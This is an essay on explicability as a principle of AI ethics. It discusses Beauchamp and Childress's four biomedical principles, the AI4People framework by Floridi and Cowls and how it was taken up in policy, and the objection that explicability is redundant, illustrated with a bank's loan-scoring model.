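# Explicability as a principle of AI ethics, and levels of abstraction in explaining AI systems

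## Four biomedical principles and the problem of opaque AI

In AI ethics, explicability is the principle that people should be able to learn how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues proposed it in *AI4People* (2018), a set of recommendations for AI policy in Europe, as an addition to four principles long used in medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They meant it to cover what the four leave out, so the case for it depends a good deal on what the four already include.

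When a bank uses an AI system to assess a loan application and refuses it, the applicant wants to know what in her file counted against her and whether she can do anything about it. The engineer who maintains the system wants to know whether it still predicts defaults as well as it did last year. A regulator will ask whether the bank refuses people from some neighbourhoods more often than people elsewhere with the same finances, and who at the bank has to answer for it if so. A good explanation for one of them can be nearly useless to the others. A table of error rates, for example, would satisfy the engineer but wouldn't tell the applicant why she was refused. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that anyone who calls for transparent algorithms has to say to whom they should be transparent, with candidates including the general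 public, auditors, legislators and the developers themselves.

Whether the bank owes any of these people an answer is a moral question, and the medical principles are one way of approaching it.

### The four principles

Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook whose first edition came out in 1979, set up the framework that bioethicists still argue about. Before the 1970s, as Tom Beauchamp tells it in his chapter for Ashcroft, Dawson and colleagues (2007), *Principles of Health Care Ethics*, medical ethics in Europe and America was largely a matter of maximising medical benefit and keeping risks down, and the Hippocratic tradition had neglected problems of truthfulness, privacy and justice. He and James Childress wanted to shift the emphasis towards the patient's own choices and towards social concerns. His short definitions run roughly as follows:

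- Respect for autonomy requires respect for the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons.
- Non-maleficence requires us not to cause harm to others.
- Beneficence is a group of principles that require us to prevent harm, to provide benefits, and to balance benefits against risks and costs.
- Justice is a group of principles that require a fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

*The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes non-maleficence from beneficence by what each requires. Rules of non-maleficence prohibit actions, bind us impartially towards everybody, and give moral reasons for legal prohibitions. Rules of beneficence require us to act, do not always bind us impartially, and rarely justify punishing a person who fails to act. In the loan case, a bank that refuses a sound applicant because a clerk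 mistyped her income has plausibly harmed her. The claim that the bank should lend to her because the money would do her good is much weaker. The philosopher Bernard Gert went further and denied that there is any general obligation to help others. He thought helping was an ideal that becomes a duty only for people in particular roles, such as doctors.

Respect for autonomy matters most for explicability because it already includes a duty to inform. Beauchamp divides it into a negative obligation, not to subject people's autonomous actions to controlling constraints, and a positive one. The positive obligation requires professionals in medicine and research to disclose information, make sure the patient understands it and is choosing voluntarily, and help her decide well. Beauchamp counts manipulative underdisclosure as one way to violate this obligation. A surgeon who hands a patient pages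 of risk statistics and leaves the room also fails to meet it, because disclosure alone does not ensure that she understands them.

In medicine, questions of justice usually concern scarce resources, such as who gets an experimental treatment. The regulator's question about neighbourhoods is similar, because it concerns how the bank distributes the benefit of credit and the burden of wrong refusals among applicants.

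### Weighing one principle against another

When Beauchamp and Childress began lecturing together at Georgetown University in the 1970s, Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism, which holds that the results of an act decide whether it is right. Childress favoured a form of deontology, which holds that we have duties that do not reduce to producing good results. They found they could still agree on the principles. Smith explains in *Principled effects*, a chapter on the textbook's influence, that this is why they call their approach "mid-level": it sits below grand theories such as utilitarianism, and its principles are more general than those of casuistry, which reasons from particular cases. Childress and Kahn recall in *In Memoriam*, a 2025 tribute to Beauchamp, that the approach's usual name, principlism, came from two of its toughest critics, Gert and Danner Clouser. From the fourth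 edition on, Beauchamp and Childress also claimed that the principles derive from a common morality that all morally committed people accept.

Each principle binds only prima facie, a term that goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* explains that a prima facie duty holds unless it conflicts with a stronger one, and that a person finds her actual duty by weighing all the competing duties in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress insist that no principle outranks another in advance. Readers have often suspected them of ranking autonomy highest, but they deny it, citing quarantine and warnings that breach a patient's confidentiality to protect someone else.

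Earlier moralists ranked the principles. Thomas Percival, the British physician who wrote the first developed modern account of health care ethics, put avoiding harm first and concluded that a patient loses his right to the truth when an honest answer might kill him. A principlist would first have to ask how likely the harm is, how much the patient wants to know, and perhaps whether the doctor could break the news in stages.

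Beauchamp and Childress call this kind of reasoning balancing. *Compassionate Principlism*, which argues for an alternative to their framework, discusses their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers how urgently the boy needs to go, whether they could go another time, and whether a colleague could handle the emergency. If the patient will probably die without her, she should stay. Another method, specification, turns a general norm into a narrower policy. For example, a bank might specify respect for autonomy as a rule that every refusal letter must give the main reason for the decision.

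Critics complain that the four principles yield no clear answers and are too abstract to guide anyone. Beauchamp and Childress reply that specification and balancing connect abstract principles to concrete judgements. But this reply does not show that two careful people who followed that procedure would reach the same verdict. The critics seem to be right on this point, though Beauchamp and Childress have never promised otherwise. They doubt that any general moral theory has produced a complete system of norms for health care, and they accept some conflict and ambiguity in their own.

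The procedure does need facts, because the principles have so little content that nearly everything depends on the particulars of the case. The physician in the example can find these out, for instance by calling a colleague to ask whether he is free.

### Rules and weights

Brent Mittelstadt, a critic of principle-based AI ethics, has objected that biomedical principles are specific to a setting quite unlike that of AI. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, a paper on teaching ethics to engineers, replies that if the four principles express the most general norms of common morality, they should hold wherever people can help or wrong each other. The paper matches each principle with a concern about AI. For example, it pairs autonomy with recommender systems, and justice with the misuse of risk-assessment algorithms in the courts. This reply works for the principles at their most general,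 but less well for the duties that come with a profession. Beauchamp places the duty to disclose and to check for understanding on professionals in health care and research, a group that does not include loan officers, for example.

The way people now build AI systems also raises a question that the physician did not face. In a rule-based program, a programmer writes down conditions and the computer applies them. For example, one line of a lending program might refuse any applicant whose debts exceed a fixed share of her income. Anyone who can read the line knows what it does and, with some effort, can find out who wrote it and ask why.

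A trained model comes about in another way. Engineers choose a general form of calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. They then run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of past cases, such as loans that earlier customers did or did not repay. In the simplest version the calculation is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is the weight on that fact, and the bank refuses anybody whose score s falls below some threshold. A person can still read this. If the weight on existing debt is large and negative, debt counts heavily against an applicant. But in a neural network, the kind of trained model behind most current AI, the computer calculates many such sums at once, bends each result with a non-linear function, and feeds the results into further sums, layer upon layer. The effect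 of debt on the output then depends on the values of the other facts, and no single weight amounts to a policy on debt. An engineer could print out every weight and still be unable to say in a sentence why this application failed. Nor did anyone at the bank choose the weights one by one, so there is no author of the rule to go and ask.

A rule-based program with a hundred thousand interlocking rules may be too complex for anyone to follow, while some trained models are small enough to follow by hand. Larsson and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should always try to use models that people can interpret directly when the stakes are high, rather than rely on after-the-fact explanations of a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow.

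So a person who wants to weigh benefit, harm, choice and fairness in the loan case may lack the facts she needs. She first has to ask whether anyone can find out what the system does and why. Floridi and colleagues list automated decisions about creditworthiness among the common uses of AI where responsibility can be lost, because people come to see the system as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond control. Their argument for a fifth principle starts from this worry.

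The regulator can still count refusals by neighbourhood without examining the model's inner workings, and the count may be enough to show that something is wrong. However, it will not show which part of the model produced the pattern. The applicant is worse off because she has only her own refusal to go on.

### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a system opaque may mean different things. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), a paper on algorithms that sort and rank people and messages, from spam filters to credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the skill to use it. The third arises from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which engineers apply it.

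A court or legislature could in principle end secrecy simply by ordering disclosure, but the bank will object that competitors would copy its scoring method or that fraudsters would learn how to get round it. These objections are sometimes valid. Larsson and colleagues describe the law here as a trade-off between the public's need to supervise AI systems and the interests in security and fair competition that secrecy protects.

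If the problem is illiteracy, the applicant needs teaching or someone who can read the material for them. Governments and expert groups often recommend "AI literacy", but Larsson and colleagues are wary of it as a policy. It can shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users, who must educate themselves, keep up with the technology and take action, while the company that built the system carries on as before.

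The third sort, complexity, is the hardest to remove, because skill alone is not enough. The bank's engineer, with years of training and full access to the model, may still not know why it refused this applicant. Researchers have built many techniques to help, known as explainable AI. Larsson and colleagues report a 2020 test of some of them by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, in which even data scientists misused visual explanations, trusted them too much, and failed to notice when the models were going wrong. Better tools may do better, but the result is evidence that opacity is a problem for experts as well as laypeople.

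A single refusal can involve all three. If the bank published its model's weights, they would no longer be secret, but the applicant still couldn't tell from a long list of numbers why the bank refused.

### Four words that people confuse

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, whether or not anyone can understand that information. Explainability is the technical capacity of a system, or of tools added to it, to give details or reasons that make clear how the system works. Explicability combines intelligibility, an answer to the question "how does it work?", with accountability, an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"

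A system can have transparency, intelligibility or accountability without the others. Cookie banners were supposed to make data collection on European websites more transparent, but they offered very little intelligibility. Larsson and colleagues point to studies in which most consumers did not understand such notices, or found them so long that they gave up reading. A bank could similarly accept accountability by promising to compensate every applicant it wrongly refuses and naming the director in charge, yet have no idea how its trained model reaches a score.

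Policy writers seldom distinguish between transparency, accountability and intelligibility. When Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of AI principles, they found "transparency" in the Asilomar principles (from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference), "accountability" in a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, and "intelligibility" in a report by a British House of Lords committee. The engineers' association IEEE used both "transparency" and "accountability". Floridi and colleagues read all of these as versions of a single demand to understand how AI systems make decisions and to hold that process to account. This reading is generous, because a committee that asks for accountability may mainly want someone to answer for any damage, which does not require anyone to understand how the system works.

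## How explicability became the fifth principle

The committee that proposed explicability was part of AI4People, a project launched in February 2018 by Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired the committee of twelve experts, and Josh Cowls was the rapporteur. So many organisations had already issued principles for AI that Floridi and colleagues thought another set would be redundant. They instead compared some of the existing sets and based their advice to European policy makers on what these had in common.

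The comparison went through three versions. The first, in Cowls and Floridi's *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (June 2018), covered five documents with 44 principles in total. The November paper added a sixth document with three more principles, bringing the total to 47. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) published the comparison on its own and explained how they had chosen the documents. Each had to be no more than three years old and concern AI's effect on society as a whole, which ruled out codes for a single industry. Each also had to be "highly reputable", which they took to mean published by an authoritative organisation with many kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope.

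### Sorting 47 principles

The six documents on their list are the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017); a draft of the Montreal Declaration, sponsored by the University of Montreal; the second version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which had about 250 contributors; a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the European Commission's ethics advisers; five principles from the House of Lords report; and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups.

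| Document | Principles counted | Wording quoted for explicability |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | 18 of 23 | "transparency" |
| Montreal (draft) | 7 | none |
| IEEE | 5 | "transparency" and "accountability" |
| European Group on Ethics | 9 | "accountability" in 2018, "transparency" in 2019 |
| House of Lords | 5 | "intelligibility" |
| Partnership on AI | 3 of 8 | "understandable and interpretable" |

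(The papers give only the total. The nine for the European Group on Ethics is what remains after subtracting the rest.)

Floridi and colleagues fitted most of the material under the biomedical headings without much trouble. Beneficence covered Montreal's and the IEEE's appeals to well-being, the "common good" of the Lords and Asilomar, and the European Group's demand that AI help preserve the conditions for life on the planet. Non-maleficence included privacy, the misuse of AI and the danger of an arms race. Justice covered three rather different aims: using AI to correct past discrimination, sharing its benefits, and protecting existing social arrangements such as health insurance from new harms.

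Autonomy needed more adjustment, because patients usually lose it against their will, for instance when illness leaves them unable to decide, whereas people hand decisions to AI willingly. Floridi and colleagues therefore interpret the principle as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back later, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot.

A table in the 2019 paper marks which of the five principles occur in each document. Four of the documents have all five, the Partnership on AI's has four, and the IEEE's has three. The passages that Floridi and Cowls quote suggest that the last two both lack autonomy and that the IEEE's also lacks justice. The table marks explicability for every document, so by their count it appears in more of them than autonomy or justice, two of the principles they started with.

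### The patient and the doctor

Floridi and colleagues also argue that explicability is a separate principle, which its frequency in the documents would not establish by itself. Their argument begins with an ambiguity in the documents about who is supposed to do what. The Asilomar principles call for AI technologies to benefit people, as if the technology were the agent. The Montreal Declaration calls for the *development* of AI to promote justice, which puts the duty on developers. The Lords want citizens to flourish "alongside" AI. The warnings about harm are also unclear about whether we should guard against the developers or the technology, or, as Floridi and colleagues put it, Frankenstein or his monster.

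In medicine, it is fairly clear that the doctor prescribes the treatment and the patient receives it, and the four principles of bioethics mostly guide how the doctor should behave towards the patient. When the treatment is AI, it is less clear whether we are the doctor or the patient. Floridi and colleagues think we must settle this before we ask whether the treatment works, and they call this need the "core justification" for adding explicability, a principle that does not come from bioethics.

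Their answer is that we could be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. In the loan case, the engineer who maintains the bank's model is in the doctor's position at work, but she is a patient when she applies for a mortgage at another bank. Most people are never in the doctor's position, because only a small fraction of humanity designs and develops AI systems. These systems are changing the lives of nearly everyone else, and their workings are often invisible or unintelligible to all but the most expert observers, and perhaps to them too.

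People in the patient's position therefore need both parts of explicability: intelligibility, which is a matter of knowledge, and accountability, which is a matter of ethics. The June draft already joined the two but did not yet pair each with a question. It also referred to holding "the technology" accountable, including its human developers. The November version corrects this to the people and organisations that develop and deploy the technology.

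Floridi and colleagues do not adequately support the step from unequal positions to a new principle. Patients have always known less than their doctors, and principlism already addresses this through the duty to inform, which is part of respect for autonomy. Two other features of AI seem to me to offer more promising support.

The people who build or deploy an AI system may not understand it either, and the people it affects often cannot tell who built or deployed it. A loan applicant may never learn which firm trained the model that scored her, whereas a patient has usually met her doctor. Floridi and colleagues mention both problems but do not explain why a stronger duty to inform, under the principle of autonomy, would not address them.

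They also argue that the other four principles depend on explicability, and this enabling argument is probably the better known part of their case. For AI to do good and avoid harm, we must understand what good or harm it is doing to society, and how. A bank may sincerely believe that its model gives credit to people whom loan officers used to turn away, but it can't know this until somebody finds out what the model does. For AI to promote autonomy, we must know how it would act in our place when we choose who should decide. The bank's directors can't sensibly choose between the model and the loan officers without knowing how the model would act. For AI to be just, we must know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, and that requires some understanding of why it went wrong.

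These are all reasonable claims, but they call for different sorts of knowledge. A regulator can discover a good deal of harm simply by counting refusals. The directors could compare the model's past decisions with those of the loan officers. Justice seems to need the most detailed explanation, because the blame might lie with whoever supplied the data, whoever trained the model, or the manager who set the threshold, and we can't tell which until we know what happened. The 2019 paper goes some way towards recognising this. It adds that intelligibility is meant both for non-experts, such as patients and business customers, and for experts, such as engineers. (Whether a principle whose job is to serve other principles is an ethical principle at all is a further question, and philosophers disagree about it.)

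### How well the documents support the fifth principle

Floridi and colleagues write that all six documents refer to the need to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account, but they quote wording from only five. They quote none from the Montreal document, whose seven draft principles appear in full in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018). None of the seven mentions transparency, intelligibility or accountability. The closest is the privacy principle, which would let people see their personal data and "the kinds of information that any algorithm might use". The loan applicant could then learn that the bank looks at her debts, but not how much they counted or why it refused her.

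Montreal also has a principle of responsibility, which asks those who develop AI to work against the risks it creates. Floridi and colleagues quote it under non-maleficence. It could also be read as a call for accountability, but Atomium–EISMD's *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, a short summary of the project, assigns each principle to only one of the five headings. Floridi and colleagues may have had another passage in mind when they gave Montreal its mark for explicability, but readers cannot check because neither paper lists where each of the 47 principles went. The Montreal text was a draft, and the final declaration, which followed a public consultation, had ten principles.

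Both 2018 papers give the European Group on Ethics' word for the fifth principle as "accountability", while the 2019 paper gives it as "transparency" and doesn't explain the change. The change matters because the two words mean different things, and explicability combines both demands. Going by the quoted wording, only the IEEE document includes both. The Asilomar, Lords and Partnership on AI documents include some form of transparency or intelligibility.

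The word "transparency" also makes the Asilomar principles look more demanding than they are. They require it in only two situations: if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why, and if it takes part in a judicial decision, it should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, complained within weeks of the conference that this was "much too narrow". Asilomar does not give the loan applicant a right to hear why she was refused. She could perhaps argue that a wrongful refusal is a harm, but that would require only that someone be able to discover the reason. Asilomar's separate principle on the responsibility of designers and builders would have been better evidence for the accountability half of explicability than anything the papers quote from Asilomar.

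Floridi and Cowls also claim that the five principles capture all 47 of the principles they compared, but they reached that number by leaving out ten others. They dropped Asilomar's five "research issues" because these concern the practicalities of AI development in academia and industry, and five of the Partnership's eight tenets because these are objectives for the organisation itself. The reasons are sensible, but removing the material that fits worst makes complete coverage easier to achieve. One of the dropped Asilomar principles was a culture of transparency among AI researchers, which might have supported their case. Some of the remaining principles do not fit very well either. Asilomar's "capability caution" is advice against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, which is a point about forecasting, but they put it under non-maleficence. The Lords' principle that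 AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people goes under autonomy, though it reads more like a prohibition on harm.

The documents are also not independent of one another. Asilomar and the Partnership on AI use identical words for one goal, that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Agreement between two texts counts for less if the drafters of one had read the other, and by 2018 people writing AI principles were presumably reading each other's all the time.

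My biggest doubt

 is about privacy. Floridi and colleagues find it in all six documents: as a principle in five, and as part of human rights in the IEEE's. That is as good a record as explicability has, and yet privacy becomes a part of non-maleficence while explicability gets a heading of its own. They could reply that a breach of privacy is a kind of harm, whereas a system can be opaque without harming anybody. That may be right, but it is an argument about what the concepts mean, and no amount of counting would establish it.

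Thagard (2020), in *Supplement to Bots and Beasts, ch. 8*, sorted 68 principles from eight proposals, including those of the IEEE, Google, Microsoft and the European Commission, under the four biomedical headings alone. He allowed a principle to fall under several headings at once. All eight principles in the version of the IEEE's list that he used fit under these headings, as did all fifteen of the European Commission's. Whether a sorting uses a fifth heading therefore depends on whether the sorter starts with one. The comparison is decent evidence that many drafters wanted AI systems to be understandable, or wanted someone to answer for them, but the case for a separate principle has to come from the argument about patients and doctors, and from the claim that the other principles depend on it.

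### Explanations for individuals and for courts

Floridi and colleagues end their paper with twenty recommendations, two of which propose policies based on explicability. Recommendation 4 calls for a framework to make AI systems more explicable when they make socially significant decisions. It would let people ask for a plain and factual account of the decision-making process, especially when the consequences are unwelcome. Floridi and colleagues expect different industries to need different frameworks, and they want professional associations to help write them, along with experts in science, business, law and ethics.

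An explanation of the decision-making *process* could be either a general account of how the bank scores applications, which would be the same for everybody, or the reason the bank refused this applicant. She would presumably want the second. The recommendation is clearer about how plain the language should be, since elsewhere in the paper Floridi and colleagues want society to settle the terms of its relationship with AI on grounds that a person "on the street" could readily understand.

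Recommendation 5 calls for legal procedures and better computing infrastructure in the justice system, so that judges can scrutinise algorithmic decisions in court. In intellectual property disputes, this may mean disclosing commercially sensitive information. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, the paper suggests technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A bank might in principle use one to prove that it had applied the same model to every applicant, while keeping the model secret. The court could then check the bank's claim but would still not know why the model refused anyone, so this remedy helps with accountability but does little for intelligibility.

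Recommendation 7 covers accountability more fully. It proposes ways for people to obtain redress, such as an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints procedure and compulsory liability insurance for some products, and it requires that accountability be clearly assigned to humans or organisations. Floridi and colleagues note that any such scheme would probably rely on the framework for explanations in Recommendation 4. This applies their argument about justice in practice, since an applicant who wants compensation must first be able to show what went wrong.

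### Uptake in Europe and beyond

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which Floridi and Cowls describe as having "largely adopted" their framework. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) lists the group's principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. This list keeps the term "explicability" but does not include beneficence as a separate principle, although the 2019 table shows all five principles in the guidelines.

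Floridi was a member of the expert group, as the 2019 paper discloses. The guidelines are therefore good evidence that the framework had influence, but they don't show that another group independently arrived at the same five principles.

On 22 May 2019, the 36 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and six others adopted a recommendation on AI. Floridi and Cowls say that the European guidelines influenced it. The recommendation contains most of what Floridi and colleagues wanted, but arranges it differently. It does not use the word "explicability", and splits the idea between two of its five principles, "transparency and explainability" and "accountability". Another principle combines human-centred values and fairness, and Morley and colleagues match it with both autonomy and justice.

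Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by the Chinese science ministry and the city government, released fifteen principles of its own. Morley and colleagues note that the instruction to "be ethical" includes making AI transparent, explainable and predictable, as well as reducing bias. They conclude that a consensus is emerging but call it "fragile", because the terms vary between documents and no law prevents a country or company from switching to a more convenient set. Floridi was more confident in his introduction to a 2021 essay collection, where he wrote that the EU, the OECD and China had converged on very similar principles.

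Later international texts have mostly followed the OECD's arrangement. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, has one principle for transparency and explainability and another for responsibility and accountability. The OECD kept its own two principles separate when it revised its recommendation in May 2024. Neither recommendation is legally binding, though European legislation has since created some binding duties to explain.

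### Larger reviews of AI principles

Six documents is a small sample. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what these mean. Vayena also sat on the AI4People committee, but the review used a different method. The researchers searched extensively for documents and coded their themes by hand, without starting from the biomedical headings.

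Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, reports that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 87% of 84 documents, and that responsibility appeared in 71%. This gives explicability some support, since both of its halves are common in a much larger sample. The biomedical framework around it gets less support, since beneficence appeared in 49% of the documents and freedom and autonomy in only 40%. Someone building a set of principles from these frequencies alone would begin with transparency and might not consider the biomedical framework.

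Dotan compares this review with four others, including the one by Floridi and Cowls. Jessica Fjeld and others examined 36 documents and found accountability in 97% and transparency and explainability in 94%. Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 and found accountability in 77% and transparency or openness in 73%. The percentages depend on which documents are chosen and how they are coded, and a review of the reviews would require the same choices. Dotan doubts that anyone will ever extract a unique core set of principles from this literature.

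She also doubts that everyone should adopt such a set if it existed. Most of the documents come from North America and Europe, and Hagendorff found that men wrote most of those he examined. Floridi and Cowls concede that their six documents came either from initiatives with global scope or from Western liberal democracies, and they say the framework would benefit from other perspectives, particularly China's. A report for the Council of Europe likewise urged support for organisations in Africa and South America to write their own principles. The writers' interests may matter as much as their location. In a keyword search of 27 proposals, Yi Zeng and others found that governments mention accountability much less than companies, universities or charities do. Governments use AI to make decisions about people, which gives them a motive to leave accountability out.

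The other four reviews all count transparency and accountability (or responsibility) as separate themes. Floridi and Cowls combine them because they believe that holding someone accountable for a bad outcome requires some understanding of why it came about. The US policy council of the ACM, the main association of computer scientists, had already rejected that condition in its January 2017 principles, which Robohub reprints. The council encourages institutions to explain their algorithms' decisions, but it also holds them responsible for those decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reached them. On this view, the bank must answer for a wrongful refusal even if its engineers cannot work out what happened.

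## Whether explicability is an ethical principle in its own right

Floridi and colleagues defend explicability largely as a help to the other four principles, and some philosophers think this defence implies that it isn't a principle in its own right. If we want to understand the bank's model only because we care about harm, choice and fairness, then those are the principles, and understanding the model is a means of following them. Robbins (2019) raises a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. He argues that certain decisions require an explanation whoever makes them, so the duty to explain should attach to those decisions rather than to AI.

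The answer affects how much opacity should count against a system. If explicability is a principle to be weighed alongside the other four, the bank has a reason to avoid an opaque model even when using it wrongs nobody in any other way. If explicability is only a means of serving those four, the bank has that reason only when opacity puts one of them at risk.

### The redundancy objection

Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger made the objection for radiology, where doctors use trained models to help read scans. They argued that the four biomedical principles already supply the reasons that professional bodies in radiology give for wanting explicable AI. Beneficence and non-maleficence require doctors to explain their reasoning, and encourage developers to build systems that people can oversee. Respect for autonomy requires an honest exchange in which the patient comes to understand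 her situation. Justice requires that she be able to understand a result and appeal against it. They acknowledge that other fields have lengthened the list, such as public health with a seven-principle framework and global health nursing with a ten-principle one. They also accept that AI brings the developer into what used to be a matter between doctor and patient, but they still see no need for a fifth principle.

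Other philosophers have extended the objection to AI in general by arguing from what a principle is. For Beauchamp and Childress, a principle is a general norm that guides conduct and supports more particular rules. Explicability seems to get its support from other principles. Sometimes we need to understand a system before we can follow a principle. For example, all theories of justice share the minimal rule that we should treat equals equally, and a regulator can't tell whether the bank obeys this rule without learning something about how its model treats applicants. At other times, a demand for explanation comes from working out what a principle means in a particular case, as respect for autonomy leads to informed consent before surgery. Informed consent is very important in medicine, but Beauchamp and Childress did not need to add a fifth principle to account for it.

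Critics who deny that explicability is a principle in its own right argue that when it appears to conflict with beneficence, any real conflict is between beneficence and another principle. A hospital may have to choose between an accurate model that nobody understands and a less accurate one that its doctors can follow. The critics ask why anyone would want the less accurate model. If the reason is that patients should be able to give informed consent, beneficence conflicts with autonomy. If the hospital fears a hidden bias, beneficence conflicts with justice. If nobody can give a reason of this kind, as perhaps with a system that times traffic lights, the critics see nothing to weigh against the gain in accuracy.

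This analysis fits the loan case fairly well. The applicant complains that she couldn't correct a mistake in her file, couldn't tell how to improve her chances, and couldn't find out whether the bank had treated her like everyone else. These are complaints about autonomy and justice. It is hard to name a further wrong that consists in opacity alone, and a principlist who added one would risk counting the same wrongs twice.

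### Transparency as a condition for ethics

Floridi had defended a similar view about transparency nine years before the AI4People paper. Turilli and Floridi (2009) argued in *The ethics of information transparency* that transparency is not an ethical principle but a "pro-ethical condition", which can enable or impair ethical principles depending on what an organisation discloses. Disclosure often does neither, as when a computer notifies its user of new e-mail.

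Where disclosure does matter ethically, they trace its effect to two relations, dependence and regulation. In the first, people cannot act on principles such as accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent without some information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001 because they were prone to sudden blow-outs, drivers' safety depended on the company telling them. In the second, privacy, anonymity, freedom of expression and copyright limit the flow of information, and an organisation supports these principles by disclosing those limits, for example in a consent form that states who may see a patient's data. Disclosure can also do harm. Enron's accounts gave the public partial and false information, which made the company harder to hold accountable, and easier access to medical records may help researchers save lives but also expose patients to fraud.

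Turilli and Floridi add that an organisation should disclose how it produced its information as well as the information itself. Financial statements do not show whether the people who compiled them were accurate and fair. Similarly, the regulator could not judge a bank's published approval rates if the bank did not say whom it had counted.

Explicability combines intelligibility with accountability, which Turilli and Floridi list among the ethical principles that depend on information. Their paper is therefore not simply an argument against Floridi's later principle. In their terms, explicability joins an ethical principle to one of the conditions for it, so accountability has a better claim to be a principle than intelligibility does. The critics could reply that accountability belongs under justice. Floridi and colleagues come close to saying so when they argue that just AI requires someone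 to answer for bad outcomes.

Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, rejects the idea that transparency is merely pro-ethical. He uses the word more broadly than most writers do. He calls something transparent only if the relevant information about it exists and people can find, access and understand that information, so his definition includes much of intelligibility. He accepts that disclosure can do harm, but points out that people also use their liberty to do terrible things, and nobody concludes from this that liberty is not a value.

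Hayes's positive argument starts from Robert Audi's version of W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. Sharing knowledge benefits people, depriving them of it can be unjust, and those who govern implicitly promise to be open. Hayes uses duties like these to derive a narrower one, the duty to make an object knowable to the people it concerns. A stronger duty can override it but never cancels it. He thinks a police department may refuse to tell a journalist what makes its number-plate cameras fail, since criminals could use the answer. A defendant who asks what went into a program's estimate of her risk of reoffending has a much stronger claim, because she may need the answer to contest the estimate and avoid an unfair sentence.

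Hayes shows that a duty derived from other norms can still be a real duty with its own weight. But critics of a fifth principle can accept nearly all of this. They also think explicability is morally important and derived from other norms, and what Hayes calls a "subsidiary principle" is hard to distinguish from what they call a requirement. He goes beyond them by grounding the duty partly in the value of knowledge for its own sake. If knowledge is good in itself, there is some reason to make even a harmless system knowable. But that reason applies equally to knowledge of anything else, such as beetles, and it seems too weak to decide whether a bank may use a neural network.

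### Whether a principle has to be basic

The most direct reply to the redundancy objection is *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (*Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*, 2023). It opens with a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that a hospital can admit them and treat the rest at home. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk. This was true in the training data, but only because their hospital had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the model would therefore send home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Anyone who knows about lungs could catch this error. The deeper worry is that an opaque model may contain other errors that nobody would catch, and that a doctor who knows this and uses it anyway is acting recklessly.

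The paper then disputes the critics' assumption that a principle must stand at the most general level of morality. On the early, "mid-level" version of principlism, a principle qualified because people with different moral theories could all accept it as roughly right and because it gave doctors some guidance. Explicability can meet both conditions. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both say that professionals should not use tools they know they cannot understand, and the principle gives developers and doctors a fairly definite task. It would rank below the other four principles, but principlists have ranked principles before. Raanan Gillon, a prominent British advocate of the approach, for example, calls respect for autonomy first among equals.

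A principle about other principles has a precedent in the "mutuality principle", which Joseph DeMarco proposed adding to the four in 2005. It tells people to look for ways their basic values can support one another, so that they can prevent conflicts before they have to sacrifice one value to another. DeMarco held that this principle cannot be derived from the other four because it is about them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes a parallel claim for explicability, which sets the conditions under which people can apply the four.

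This reply answers the claim that a subordinate norm can never be a principle, but it is less effective against the charge of redundancy. DeMarco's principle adds an instruction missing from the other four, none of which covers what to do when two of them threaten to conflict. Explicability requires people to find out the facts they need, which each of the four arguably requires already. For example, a surgeon who gives a transfusion without checking the patient's blood type violates non-maleficence, so the duty to check does not need a principle of its own. Agreement among moral theories does not settle much either, because they would also agree that surgeons should wash their hands, which is not a separate ethical principle.

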